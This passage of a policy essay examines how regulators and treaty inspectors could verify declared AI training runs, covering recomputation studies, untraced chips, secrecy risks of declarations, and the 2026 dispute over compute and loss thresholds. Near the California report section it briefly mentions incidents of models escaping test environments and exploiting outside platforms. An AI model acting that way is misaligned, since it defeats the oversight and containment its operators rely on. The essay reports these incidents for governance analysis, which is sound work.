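Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured this problem on three types of small model with up to 500,000 parameters. They tested ten segments per run, each 50 training steps long. When developers had invented 10% of a run, 31% to 49% of the false runs passed, depending on the type of model. The predicted maximum was 35%. When 30% was invented, 2% to 4% passed, and when 50% was invented, none did.

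The inexact calculations caused problems mainly for an image classifier. The allowed error, as a share of how far the parameters moved during the segment, ranged from 5% to 84%. One partly invented segment had an error of 58% and passed because that test allowed up to 65%. The spot-check also rejected about 3% of honest image-classifier runs.

Recomputing the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. But Nguyen and colleagues set the allowance by training a full reference model, which brought the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of retraining. No inspector could do that much computation for a frontier model. They also tested only one simple way of inventing segments, so a more skilful forger might do better.

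Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, worked with much larger language models, from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their software fingerprints the model at every update and replays 1% of the updates during training. To make the replays exact, it saves the compiled program that performed the update and runs it again. The software made training take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory.

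This software almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough to affect the model meaningfully. The earlier proof-of-training-data test often missed undeclared additions because it mainly checked whether the model had learned from the declared data. But Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with the part of the software that signs the records. That may be reasonable for academic researchers, the main intended users, but less so for a government with skilled hackers.

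The largest of these models has a hundredth as many parameters as the 200-billion-parameter model in the first section. The tests show that recomputation can take little compute, but not that it would work across tens of thousands of chips with frequent hardware failures. Purely mathematical proofs of training are further from working at that scale. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

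If two parties have run the same training program and got different results, they can find the disputed step without repeating the whole run. In *Verde* (2025), a referee finds the first checkpoint at which they disagree, and both parties re-run only the segment before it, saving more frequent checkpoints. They repeat this until they reach a single step. With 100 checkpoints in each round, they recompute about 1% of the run. A regulator can use this method only if a second party has already carried out the whole run.

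### Which methods are ready

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of many methods in November 2024 and estimated how long each would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Reproducible random starting parameters | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network sensors | High | 1–2 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
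| Accounting for all chip time | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Ruling out forged transcripts | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Recomputing parts of a run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

The estimates assume that the opponent is a determined state. Work by Liu and Sharma two years later suggests that recomputation is advancing reasonably well. The trusted data centre may be harder to establish, since inspectors would have to handle a rival's model and data there without being able to copy them.

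Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They preferred adding monitoring devices to networks over redesigning AI chips, because devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to develop. Erben and colleagues also count monitoring built into chips among the methods that still need new technology and broad international cooperation.

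A domestic regulator doesn't need to wait for the technology in the table. It can already compare estimates, request energy data and cloud records, and question staff if the figures are inconsistent. These methods should catch careless under-reporting and some deliberate fraud. Rival states have more reason to deceive each other and less access, so they would need much of that technology before relying on each other's detailed declarations.

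### Undeclared machines

None of these checks covers a cluster that the inspector doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

It is easier to find out who owns the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies with nothing to hide, but the untraced chips would still fill 90 clusters like the one in the example.

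Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Tracking would still work if a developer spread a run over many small sites. For chips already sold, inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and site visits.

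## What a declaration reveals to rivals

An inspector can check the declared size, dates and location of a training run against power records and cloud bills. A competitor could use the same details to plan a rival product, and a foreign intelligence service could use them to choose a building to break into. The amount of detail a government should require therefore depends partly on who else might read the declaration.

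### What each item gives away

The table lists what a competitor or spy could infer from each of the eight items that Belfield would have companies share. Belfield names many of the commercial risks, and the others follow from what the items contain.

| Item | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the model will probably go on sale |
| Compute | The company's budget and roughly how strong a model it expects |
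| Training data | Its research direction, and data sources worth copying |
| Expected capability | Which skills it is working on |
| Monitoring plan | When staff will copy and test checkpoints, and so when to try to steal one |
| Cluster | Its supply of chips, its costs, and a target for theft or sabotage |
| Security | Which kinds of attack it is least prepared for |
| Testers | Which outsiders will have access to the model |

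Competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive. Belfield thinks companies can publish them or report them to a government without breaking competition law, but sees more risk if a few competitors share them privately.

A description of the training data could reveal a valuable source that competitors had overlooked. It could also give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. A company might want secrecy to avoid being sued, but that is a poor reason for a government to grant it.

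How a company divides its compute reveals something about its methods. Wexcombe, the invented company whose declaration appeared earlier, planned to use about 19% of its compute for reinforcement learning. A competitor that used only 5% might conclude that it was neglecting reinforcement learning.

Forecasts of dangerous skills can expose third parties as well as the developer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI model could do to it. If a company based its forecast on tests against a copy of a power grid's control system, a full account of the tests would show an attacker where the grid was weak.

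Belfield expects the location of a run to become harder to hide even without a declaration, because satellite images show gas turbines and connections to nearby power plants. But the location is more useful to a saboteur who also knows the run's dates, since an attack in the last week of a run could do far more damage than one before it starts.

### A price and a release date from a few lines

Suppose a competitor obtains three facts from Wexcombe's declaration. The company will use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, it will run from 3 May to 29 June, and it will use 5 × 10^13 tokens. The competitor doesn't know how many chips Wexcombe has, but can work it out:

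1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 58 days ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At 40% utilisation, that takes about 60,000 recent chips, or between 40,000 and 120,000 across the usual range of 20% to 60%. At the 2024 prices mentioned earlier, the chip time costs about $84 million.

The competitor can also calculate the model's size:

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^11 parameters

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this model will need about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If the competitor's model has 2 × 10^11 parameters, it needs half as many. On similar hardware, Wexcombe will probably pay about twice as much to serve each customer, and the competitor can set its prices accordingly.

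The competitor could also estimate the earliest release date from two other lines of the declaration. Wexcombe planned to finish reinforcement learning on 28 July and then give outside testers six weeks, so it could not release the model before about 8 September without cutting the tests short. The competitor could aim to release its own model first, on 1 September.

A competitor that stole Wexcombe's plans would have had about the right figures for size and cost. It would have been wrong about the date, because the reinforcement learning ran on until 4 September, and plans go out of date as quickly for a competitor as for officials.

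### Why arms control is rare

Governments have faced a more dangerous version of this problem in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom prove that they are keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere, even when an arms race costs both sides a fortune. They argue that such inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

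In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another watches. A secret attempt succeeds in a given period with probability λ, and everyone then finds out about it. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The chance that the cheating comes to light in that period is:

λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 10% and monitoring detects half of failed attempts, the chance is 55%. If monitoring detects 90% of them, it is 91%. Opening more sites to inspectors raises τ, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if:

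openness needed to deter cheating ≤ openness the inspected state can safely allow

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the inspected state could allow any amount of openness, and in Coe and Vaynman's model the two sides would always reach a deal.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. A government that refuses to give details of a training run might likewise be protecting something other than the run.

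The United States and the Soviet Union limited how much inspections would reveal under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty allowed inspectors far less access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

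Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but other scholars give domestic politics a larger role in their explanations.

### Which items help an inspector more than an attacker

A duty to give notice should be easier to agree on than an arms treaty. It doesn't limit what either side may train, so a government gains less by hiding a run than by hiding a banned weapon. Deterring hidden runs may therefore require less openness.

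Checking the notice may still expose a great deal. Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when inspectors looking for one thing are likely to see another. A large data centre may hold a company's unreleased models, its code and its customers' files on the same machines as the declared run. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

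Biological arms control has a similar problem. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may contain valuable trade secrets, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website. Disputes over commercial confidentiality helped defeat a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

A training run's total compute and chip count are probably the best items to share. An inspector needs both figures to draw up a budget of chip time. A competitor can estimate costs from them, as with Wexcombe, but they don't help anyone steal the model.

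Sharing a data centre's location makes sense only if the site is already easy to find. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, so declaring their locations reveals little that a foreign intelligence service could not find out itself. The owner of a much smaller site would reveal far more by declaring its location.

Security measures and testers' names do almost nothing to help check the size of a run, but would help a spy decide which system to break into or which person to approach. Capability forecasts are also poor items to send to a rival government, because it cannot check them until the model exists. Code and training data are the hardest case, because an inspector needs them to recompute part of a run, but a competitor could use them to copy the whole method.

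### Capacity and intentions

An accurate notice of a large training run shows that a company has the chips and considers the model worth the money, but it shows much less about how the model will be used. A general-purpose model that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can also help an army find flaws in someone else's, and the declaration would look the same in both cases.

The developer's own plans may also fail to show whether a model will be put to military use. In June 2026, President Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Chinese official who read an American notice of a purely commercial run would have good reason to expect military use as well.

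*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states need closer monitoring when they cannot easily tell a military technology from its civilian counterpart. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware or giving it a watermark that others can verify. A rival would learn more about intentions from these differences than from a notice of training, but a government could still switch a civilian model to military work in a crisis.

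A government can also lie about a run at very little cost. It could call a military model a medical one, or try to look strong by announcing a huge run, such as one costing $84 million, that it has no plans to carry out.

Checks make a false declaration riskier, at least for companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million for giving the European Commission a false answer. The expected fine is at most €3 million if the chance of being caught is 1%, but rises to as much as €150 million if the chance is 50%. States do not fine one another, so a government caught lying mainly loses credibility, and it may already have little.

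### Whether notices calm a race or speed it up

Kreps argues that uncertainty is the main danger in a race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. States that cannot see what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst. Signs such as the scale of training and published test results would let them adjust their expectations gradually, without seeing a model's design or data. Kreps concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage.

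Missile notices offer only limited support for this argument. A launch notice is reassuring because it distinguishes a test from an attack, but a notice of a very large training run may confirm what the rival feared. Such a notice calms or alarms a government depending on whether the run is smaller or larger than that government expected.

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its AI model and decides whether to warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves. But advanced models are more likely to have such abilities, so a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and start its own next training run sooner.

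Suppose 60% of laboratories with such a finding are advanced, and the competitor speeds up if it thinks a laboratory is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If laboratories had to publish every such finding, the competitor would speed up each time one was published.

Under a voluntary system, advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they have more to lose, so a warning is weaker evidence of progress. Suppose a warning is worth 4 units to the laboratory that issues it, and that if a competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 4 units and a less advanced one loses 2. In Ding's formulas, the competitor then speeds up after half of all warnings. If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning to 6 units, laboratories issue 50% more warnings and the competitor speeds up after 75% of them, so it speeds up 2.25 times as often overall.

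The result depends on the competitor believing it can still catch up. If the lead looks unbeatable, the same news discourages the competitor. Ding's model also concerns warnings about finished tests, whereas a planned run is evidence only of effort. As a real case of competitors reacting to news, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

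Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), being behind made participants more likely to choose unsafe development, which paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. A game is weak evidence about companies, but Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, sees the same pressure in the industry. In 2025 companies typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months.

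The case for telling competing companies about one another's runs in detail looks weak. They already know that their rivals are training large models, so a notice mostly gives them a deadline to beat. The case for telling governments is better, because a government that badly overestimates a rival might do something worse than speed up its own work. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the AGI collection, considers whether a state might attack a rival's AI programme to stop it winning. Openness could help prevent such an attack by reassuring the rival. Hiding and hardening the sites could also help, but a site can't be hidden if the notice includes its address.

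Routine reporting would help too, because a notice that arrives every quarter, whatever is happening, is much less alarming than a sudden announcement. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can also sharply reduce how often a public warning makes a competitor speed up.

### Objections to the 2024 proposal

In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Under the proposal, companies would send their notices by email.

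Three industry groups objected on 11 October 2024. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email would not help if an intruder had access to the inbox. It wanted the government to keep the reports on an isolated system and restrict who could read them and how anyone could copy them out. CCIA (2024), another technology trade group, asked Commerce to describe its security procedures in the rule itself. Both groups wanted the department to collect only what it needed.

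CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets members of the public request federal records. SIIA asked Commerce to say whether it would grant one. This was probably the groups' least pressing concern, since the Defense Production Act already barred Commerce from publishing the answers in most circumstances. The complaint about email was much stronger, because hackers had broken into Commerce officials' email accounts the year before.

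All three groups also asked for less frequent reports, mainly to reduce the work. Annual reports would leave fewer files to steal, but a company could finish a 29-day run 11 months before officials heard of it.

The Chamber also mentioned briefly that writing a report would require a company to bring together staff who manage its machines, design its models, test them for dangers and forecast customer demand. The report would therefore contain information that few people inside the company normally see in one place.

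A government registry does the same for a whole industry. The Congressional Research Service warned that Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 would concentrate model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems, where malicious actors might target them.

Suppose 15 companies and the agency each have an independent 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. Reporting to the agency would raise each company's annual risk of exposure from 5% to about 10%. It would also create a roughly 5% chance each year that all 15 lose their secrets at once, which would otherwise be almost impossible.

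### Ranges, delays and sealed commitments

The simplest protection is to replace exact figures with ranges, as Anthropic has done in disclosing its compute. If Wexcombe had declared its pre-training compute as between 1 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the competitor's estimates would have widened to between $70 million and $210 million for the cost, and between about 330 billion and 1 trillion parameters for the model's size.

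Reporting only a range would also give inspectors less precise information. The two ends of that range differ by 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to train two more models at the American threshold. Officials who intend to check the run still need the exact figure, even if everyone else sees only the range.

A change of range can also reveal a run's size. If a company moves a run to the next range as soon as it passes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, readers learn its total at that point almost exactly. Publishing changes only at fixed intervals would make their estimates less precise.

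Location can be approximate as well. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would show their rough location by timing their communication with servers around the world. However, anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

Delayed disclosure works well for dates, which have little commercial value once the model is on sale, but badly for the address of a data centre that the company will use for another ten years. If the home government receives the notice at once and others see it later, the government still gets its early warning, but a foreign rival gets no reassurance while the run is under way.

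A sealed commitment lets a developer fix its declaration now and reveal it later. The developer publishes only a hash of the declaration, as it would for a training transcript. A plain hash is not safe for a short notice, because there are only 365 possible start dates in a year and 90 possible compute figures between 10^26 and 10^27 to two significant figures. A rival could hash all 32,850 combinations in seconds and see which one matched. The developer therefore has to add a long random number to the declaration before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it reveals the declaration.

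Even a properly sealed declaration gives no warning, because nobody else can read it. It proves that the developer has not changed what it declared, but the declaration may have been false from the start. The number and timing of sealed declarations also reveal how many runs a company is planning, unless it sends one every month whether or not it plans a run.

More advanced methods would let an inspector check a fact without seeing the data behind it, as the missile sensor did at the factory gate. Baker and colleagues consider this possible for training runs but say that building such methods into chips poses unsolved technical problems. They also warn that a badly designed checking system could expose secrets, so both sides would need to examine any device before connecting it to the machines.

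### Restricted access and penalties for leaks

Until those methods are ready, agencies have to protect declarations mainly by limiting who can read them. An agency could keep full notices on a separate system, let only named officials open them, and log every time they do. SIIA has suggested similar measures.

States could have a neutral body read their declarations and report only whether each side had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this would, in principle, remove the conflict between openness and security. But both sides must trust the body to be impartial and to keep out spies, and the inspections in Iraq showed how hard that is.

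Penalties can deter officials from leaking. Under the U.S. Code (2017), anyone who wilfully discloses confidential information collected under the Defense Production Act faces a fine of up to $10,000 or imprisonment. The fine is small compared with what a competitor might pay for the plans of an $84 million run, so the threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent. The rule does not cover careless disclosure, and it is unlikely to deter a foreign hacker who never enters the United States.

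The surest way to protect the most damaging details from hackers is for the agency not to hold them. A company could keep its code, security plans and testers' names on its own premises and show them to officials there. Inspections would be slower, but someone who broke into the agency's registry would find only dates, totals and a list of companies.

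## The dispute over the threshold in 2026

When the United States adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, the figure was higher than the compute used for GPT-4, but later leading models seemed likely to cross it. On 4 December 2026, however, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Some took considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site.

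McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to improved training methods rather than extra compute. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on those methods, even if training runs do not grow much.

Magic, a small American developer, had already shown that better methods could greatly reduce the compute needed for training. In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a run of about 10^23 FLOP matched the loss of the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on a set of private code with about a fiftieth of the compute. A run of about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $4 million, then beat every open pre-trained model on tests of this kind.

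*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that laws built around the scale of pre-training might soon miss the models they target, because pre-training was yielding smaller gains and companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. This explanation was only partly right, since pre-training loss at OpenAI has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. Improvements in pre-training are therefore also undermining the threshold.

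### What McCandlish did not disclose

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not say which ones exceeded the threshold. "Most" also allows for important exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an online discussion of the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN (2026) that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

The method of counting is only partly clear. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes post-training. He does not appear to have explained how Anthropic treated synthetic data, or any larger model that helped to train a smaller one. If a company trained a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and used it to train a student with another 5 × 10^25, it could truthfully report the student as below 10^26, but a newcomer without a teacher would need much more compute to make the same model. Nesov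 guesses that at least one Claude model may have been made partly this way.

Even with these gaps, the disclosure weakens the case for any duty that begins at 10^26. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a company would not have had to declare a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it expected the model to be. Under California's SB 53, the company would not have to publish a transparency report for that model, although it would remain a frontier developer if it had trained another above the threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover the run. McCandlish expects that lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring more Claude models under American rules, so at least some of them must fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

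IT之家 also reports that McCandlish thinks the 10^26 threshold left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. This is hard to confirm because the models involved belonged to OpenAI, and he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use.

### California's November report

Two weeks before McCandlish's statement, California's Government Operations Agency published a report on dangers that can't be seen from the amount of compute used to train a model. The governor presented it as a response to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and to companies' plans to have AI build new AI. Both problems can arise with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

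The report recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own. It also called for wider incident reporting, verified plans for shutting down a model, and transparency about automated AI research. The governor's announcement does not mention a compute threshold.

Standards that apply to every company need no threshold, but a duty to declare training runs does, because officials would otherwise receive vast numbers of notices about small experiments. The state had recently passed AB 1405, which created a registry of AI auditors, but it still had no registry of training runs.

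### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. California's AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25.

A tenfold cut sounds drastic, but it may not make up for the progress since 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that MIRI used in its treaty work, it fell by a factor of about 30 between Biden's order and McCandlish's statement. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would then need only:

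10^26 ÷ 3^3.1 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

On these assumptions, even a threshold of 10^25 is too high to cover that model. A tenfold cut offsets about 2.1 years of progress, so legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold. This may be difficult in California, where legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definition by regulation to meet objections to the bill, according to the California State Assembly. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

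The calculation matters only if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, better methods are a reason to lower it, and larger training runs are a reason to raise it. Whether 10^25 is too low or too high depends on the threshold's purpose, which the American and European rules never made fully clear.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. On 30 November he argued that it would impose costs on smaller developers that richer rivals could absorb more easily. He put leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure showed that this estimate was far too high for most of that year's Claude models,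 though it might be right for the very largest models.

The burden depends on what the law requires above the threshold. At 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in chip time, or about $40 million at the rate Magic paid. A firm with that much to spend can afford to send a notice, and must already do so if it sells the model in Europe. The evaluators that AB 1 would place inside companies would cost far more than a notice, and a young firm might struggle to pay for them. Sacks's objection is therefore weak against a duty to notify at 10^25 FLOP but reasonable against applying every other duty at the same threshold.

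McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic would also benefit if smaller rivals had to follow rules it already follows.

### Other triggers

Advance notice needs a trigger that the developer can check before training. The alternatives to compute differ a good deal in this respect.

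| Trigger | Can the developer know before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of 10^25 FLOP | Yes, from an estimate | Better methods let strong models fall below it |
| Size of the developer | Yes, from accounts and chip contracts | Does not show which runs matter |
| Capability tests | No, but it can forecast some results | Forecasts leave out surprises and later training |
| AI's share of AI research | Yes for the company, no for a particular run | Hard to measure |
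| Pre-training loss | No, but it can usually forecast the loss | Leaves out post-training |

**Developer size.** Anthropic's proposal already covers only large developers, and SB 53 also includes a size test. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill's definition of a large developer, to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. A size test largely answers Sacks's objection, provided the expensive duties stay tied to revenue.

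However, revenue is a poor guide to what a company can train. A company with $5 billion from investors and no product would count as small under a revenue threshold. A threshold based on annual compute spending would cover it, and the company would know that figure before any particular run.

A law could also count only the compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of this work that could be used to limit it. They would rather count some harmless work than let a company relabel important research, and they would ignore tasks that use little compute. The simplest definition counts everything an AI company does, but they would exclude some safety work and product development so that companies could keep doing it. A company could forecast its total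 from its budget. The total would suit a rule about which companies must declare their runs, but officials would need a second figure to decide which runs to ask about.

McCandlish wants regulation to take account of what models can do. Testing a model directly would solve the problem that better algorithms create for the threshold, but a developer can only test a model after training it.

Researchers have become better at forecasting the results of training runs. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviews the curves that developers use to forecast loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar curve for accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays the same. A developer could use small runs to forecast such scores for a large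 one. But the fixed ratio is a strict condition, and a forecast for a popular benchmark is little help in predicting how much later reinforcement learning will improve a model's ability to break into computers.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even finished models are becoming harder to test for skills useful in AI research. They did this work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

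A law could avoid forecasting a new model's capabilities by using the results of the developer's previous model, which the developer would already know. If that model passed a set level on a dangerous skill, the developer would have to declare its next large run, even one below the compute threshold. The rule would miss a newcomer's first model, so it would have to supplement a compute threshold.

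**AI used in AI research.** McCandlish also wants rules to depend partly on how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These describe a company at a given moment, so a rule could require a company with a high reading to declare all its large runs from then on, but they cannot show whether a particular planned run will be dangerous.

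The share of code written by AI is also easy to misread. A company where AI writes 90% of the code does not necessarily make progress ten times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run.

Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. METR's evaluators had extensive access to the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings. A confidential report to a regulator could include that evidence but would not resolve the uncertainty, so such figures are a weak basis for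 a legal duty.

### Pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by another measure, perplexity, which expresses pre-training loss as a degree of uncertainty. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. This corresponds to a loss of about 0.7 when calculated with natural logarithms.

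Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the full passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

One clear advantage of loss over compute as a trigger for notification is that it reflects better training methods. Magic's run of 10^23 FLOP and DeepSeek V4 Pro differed about fiftyfold in compute but had the same loss on private code. A loss threshold would treat them the same, while a compute threshold set between them would cover only the larger run.

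Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). The first objection was that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

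His second objection is that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss but barely weaken the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. If a model assigns zero probability to the letter Z, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might disagree about subtler ones, such as an unusual training objective.

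Third, Kaplan fears that limits on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Only the first objection fully applies to a duty to notify. A company has little reason to distort its training or switch methods just to avoid sending a form. The other two objections would matter again if notifying also led to embedded evaluators.

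Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 bits on the same 1,000 bytes of text. One divides the text into 250 tokens, for a loss of 0.8 bits per token. The other divides it into 320 tokens, for a loss of about 0.63 bits per token. The second looks better only because it spreads the same loss over more tokens. According to Davidmanheim, differences in tokenization would make Anthropic's models appear closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing by bytes instead, as Magic does, gives both models a loss of 0.2 bits per byte. Regulators would also need a shared set of test text, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily provide.

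It is less clear whether a developer can know the loss in advance. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, and Weng's curves allow developers to forecast it from small runs. But Pachocki's range is only 0.02 wide. Loss falls by that much in about seven weeks at the pace Cotra and Denain measured in OpenAI's recent models, compared with almost 11 months at the earlier pace. A forecast that missed one good idea could easily misjudge which side of the threshold a run would fall on.

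Larsen and colleagues still favour limits on loss, since companies could amend a flawed standard later. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for this purpose. For notification, loss would work better as a required line in the declaration than as the trigger, because compute is still the easiest trigger to apply in advance. Officials could then use a forecast of the loss to see which declared runs were stronger than their size suggested.

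### What cheaper models mean for treaties

A domestic regulator can lower its threshold and ask companies more questions, but treaty inspectors have a harder problem because they have to find runs that a government does not declare. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on checking compute.

If a strong model needs 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 recent chips at 40% utilisation would take about 290 days to train it. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot a site of that size. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 FLOP, 1,000 chips could train the model in the same time, at a site that satellites would probably miss.

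Declared sites become harder to check too. In the earlier example of a cluster with 50,000 chips, the inspector subtracted idle time and other recorded work, but an error of ten percentage points in the declared run's utilisation still left room for a secret run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector could therefore rule out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP but not one of 10^25. Inspectors would also have more declarations to check, because chips that complete one run of 10^26 FLOP can complete ten of 10^25 in the same time.

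Some treaty drafts would not cover the most efficient runs. Two of the four drafts with compute thresholds start licensing or monitoring at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute used in Magic's largest run. The MIRI draft would cover that run, but its ban on some AI research matters more to the plan than it first appears, because methods are improving rapidly.

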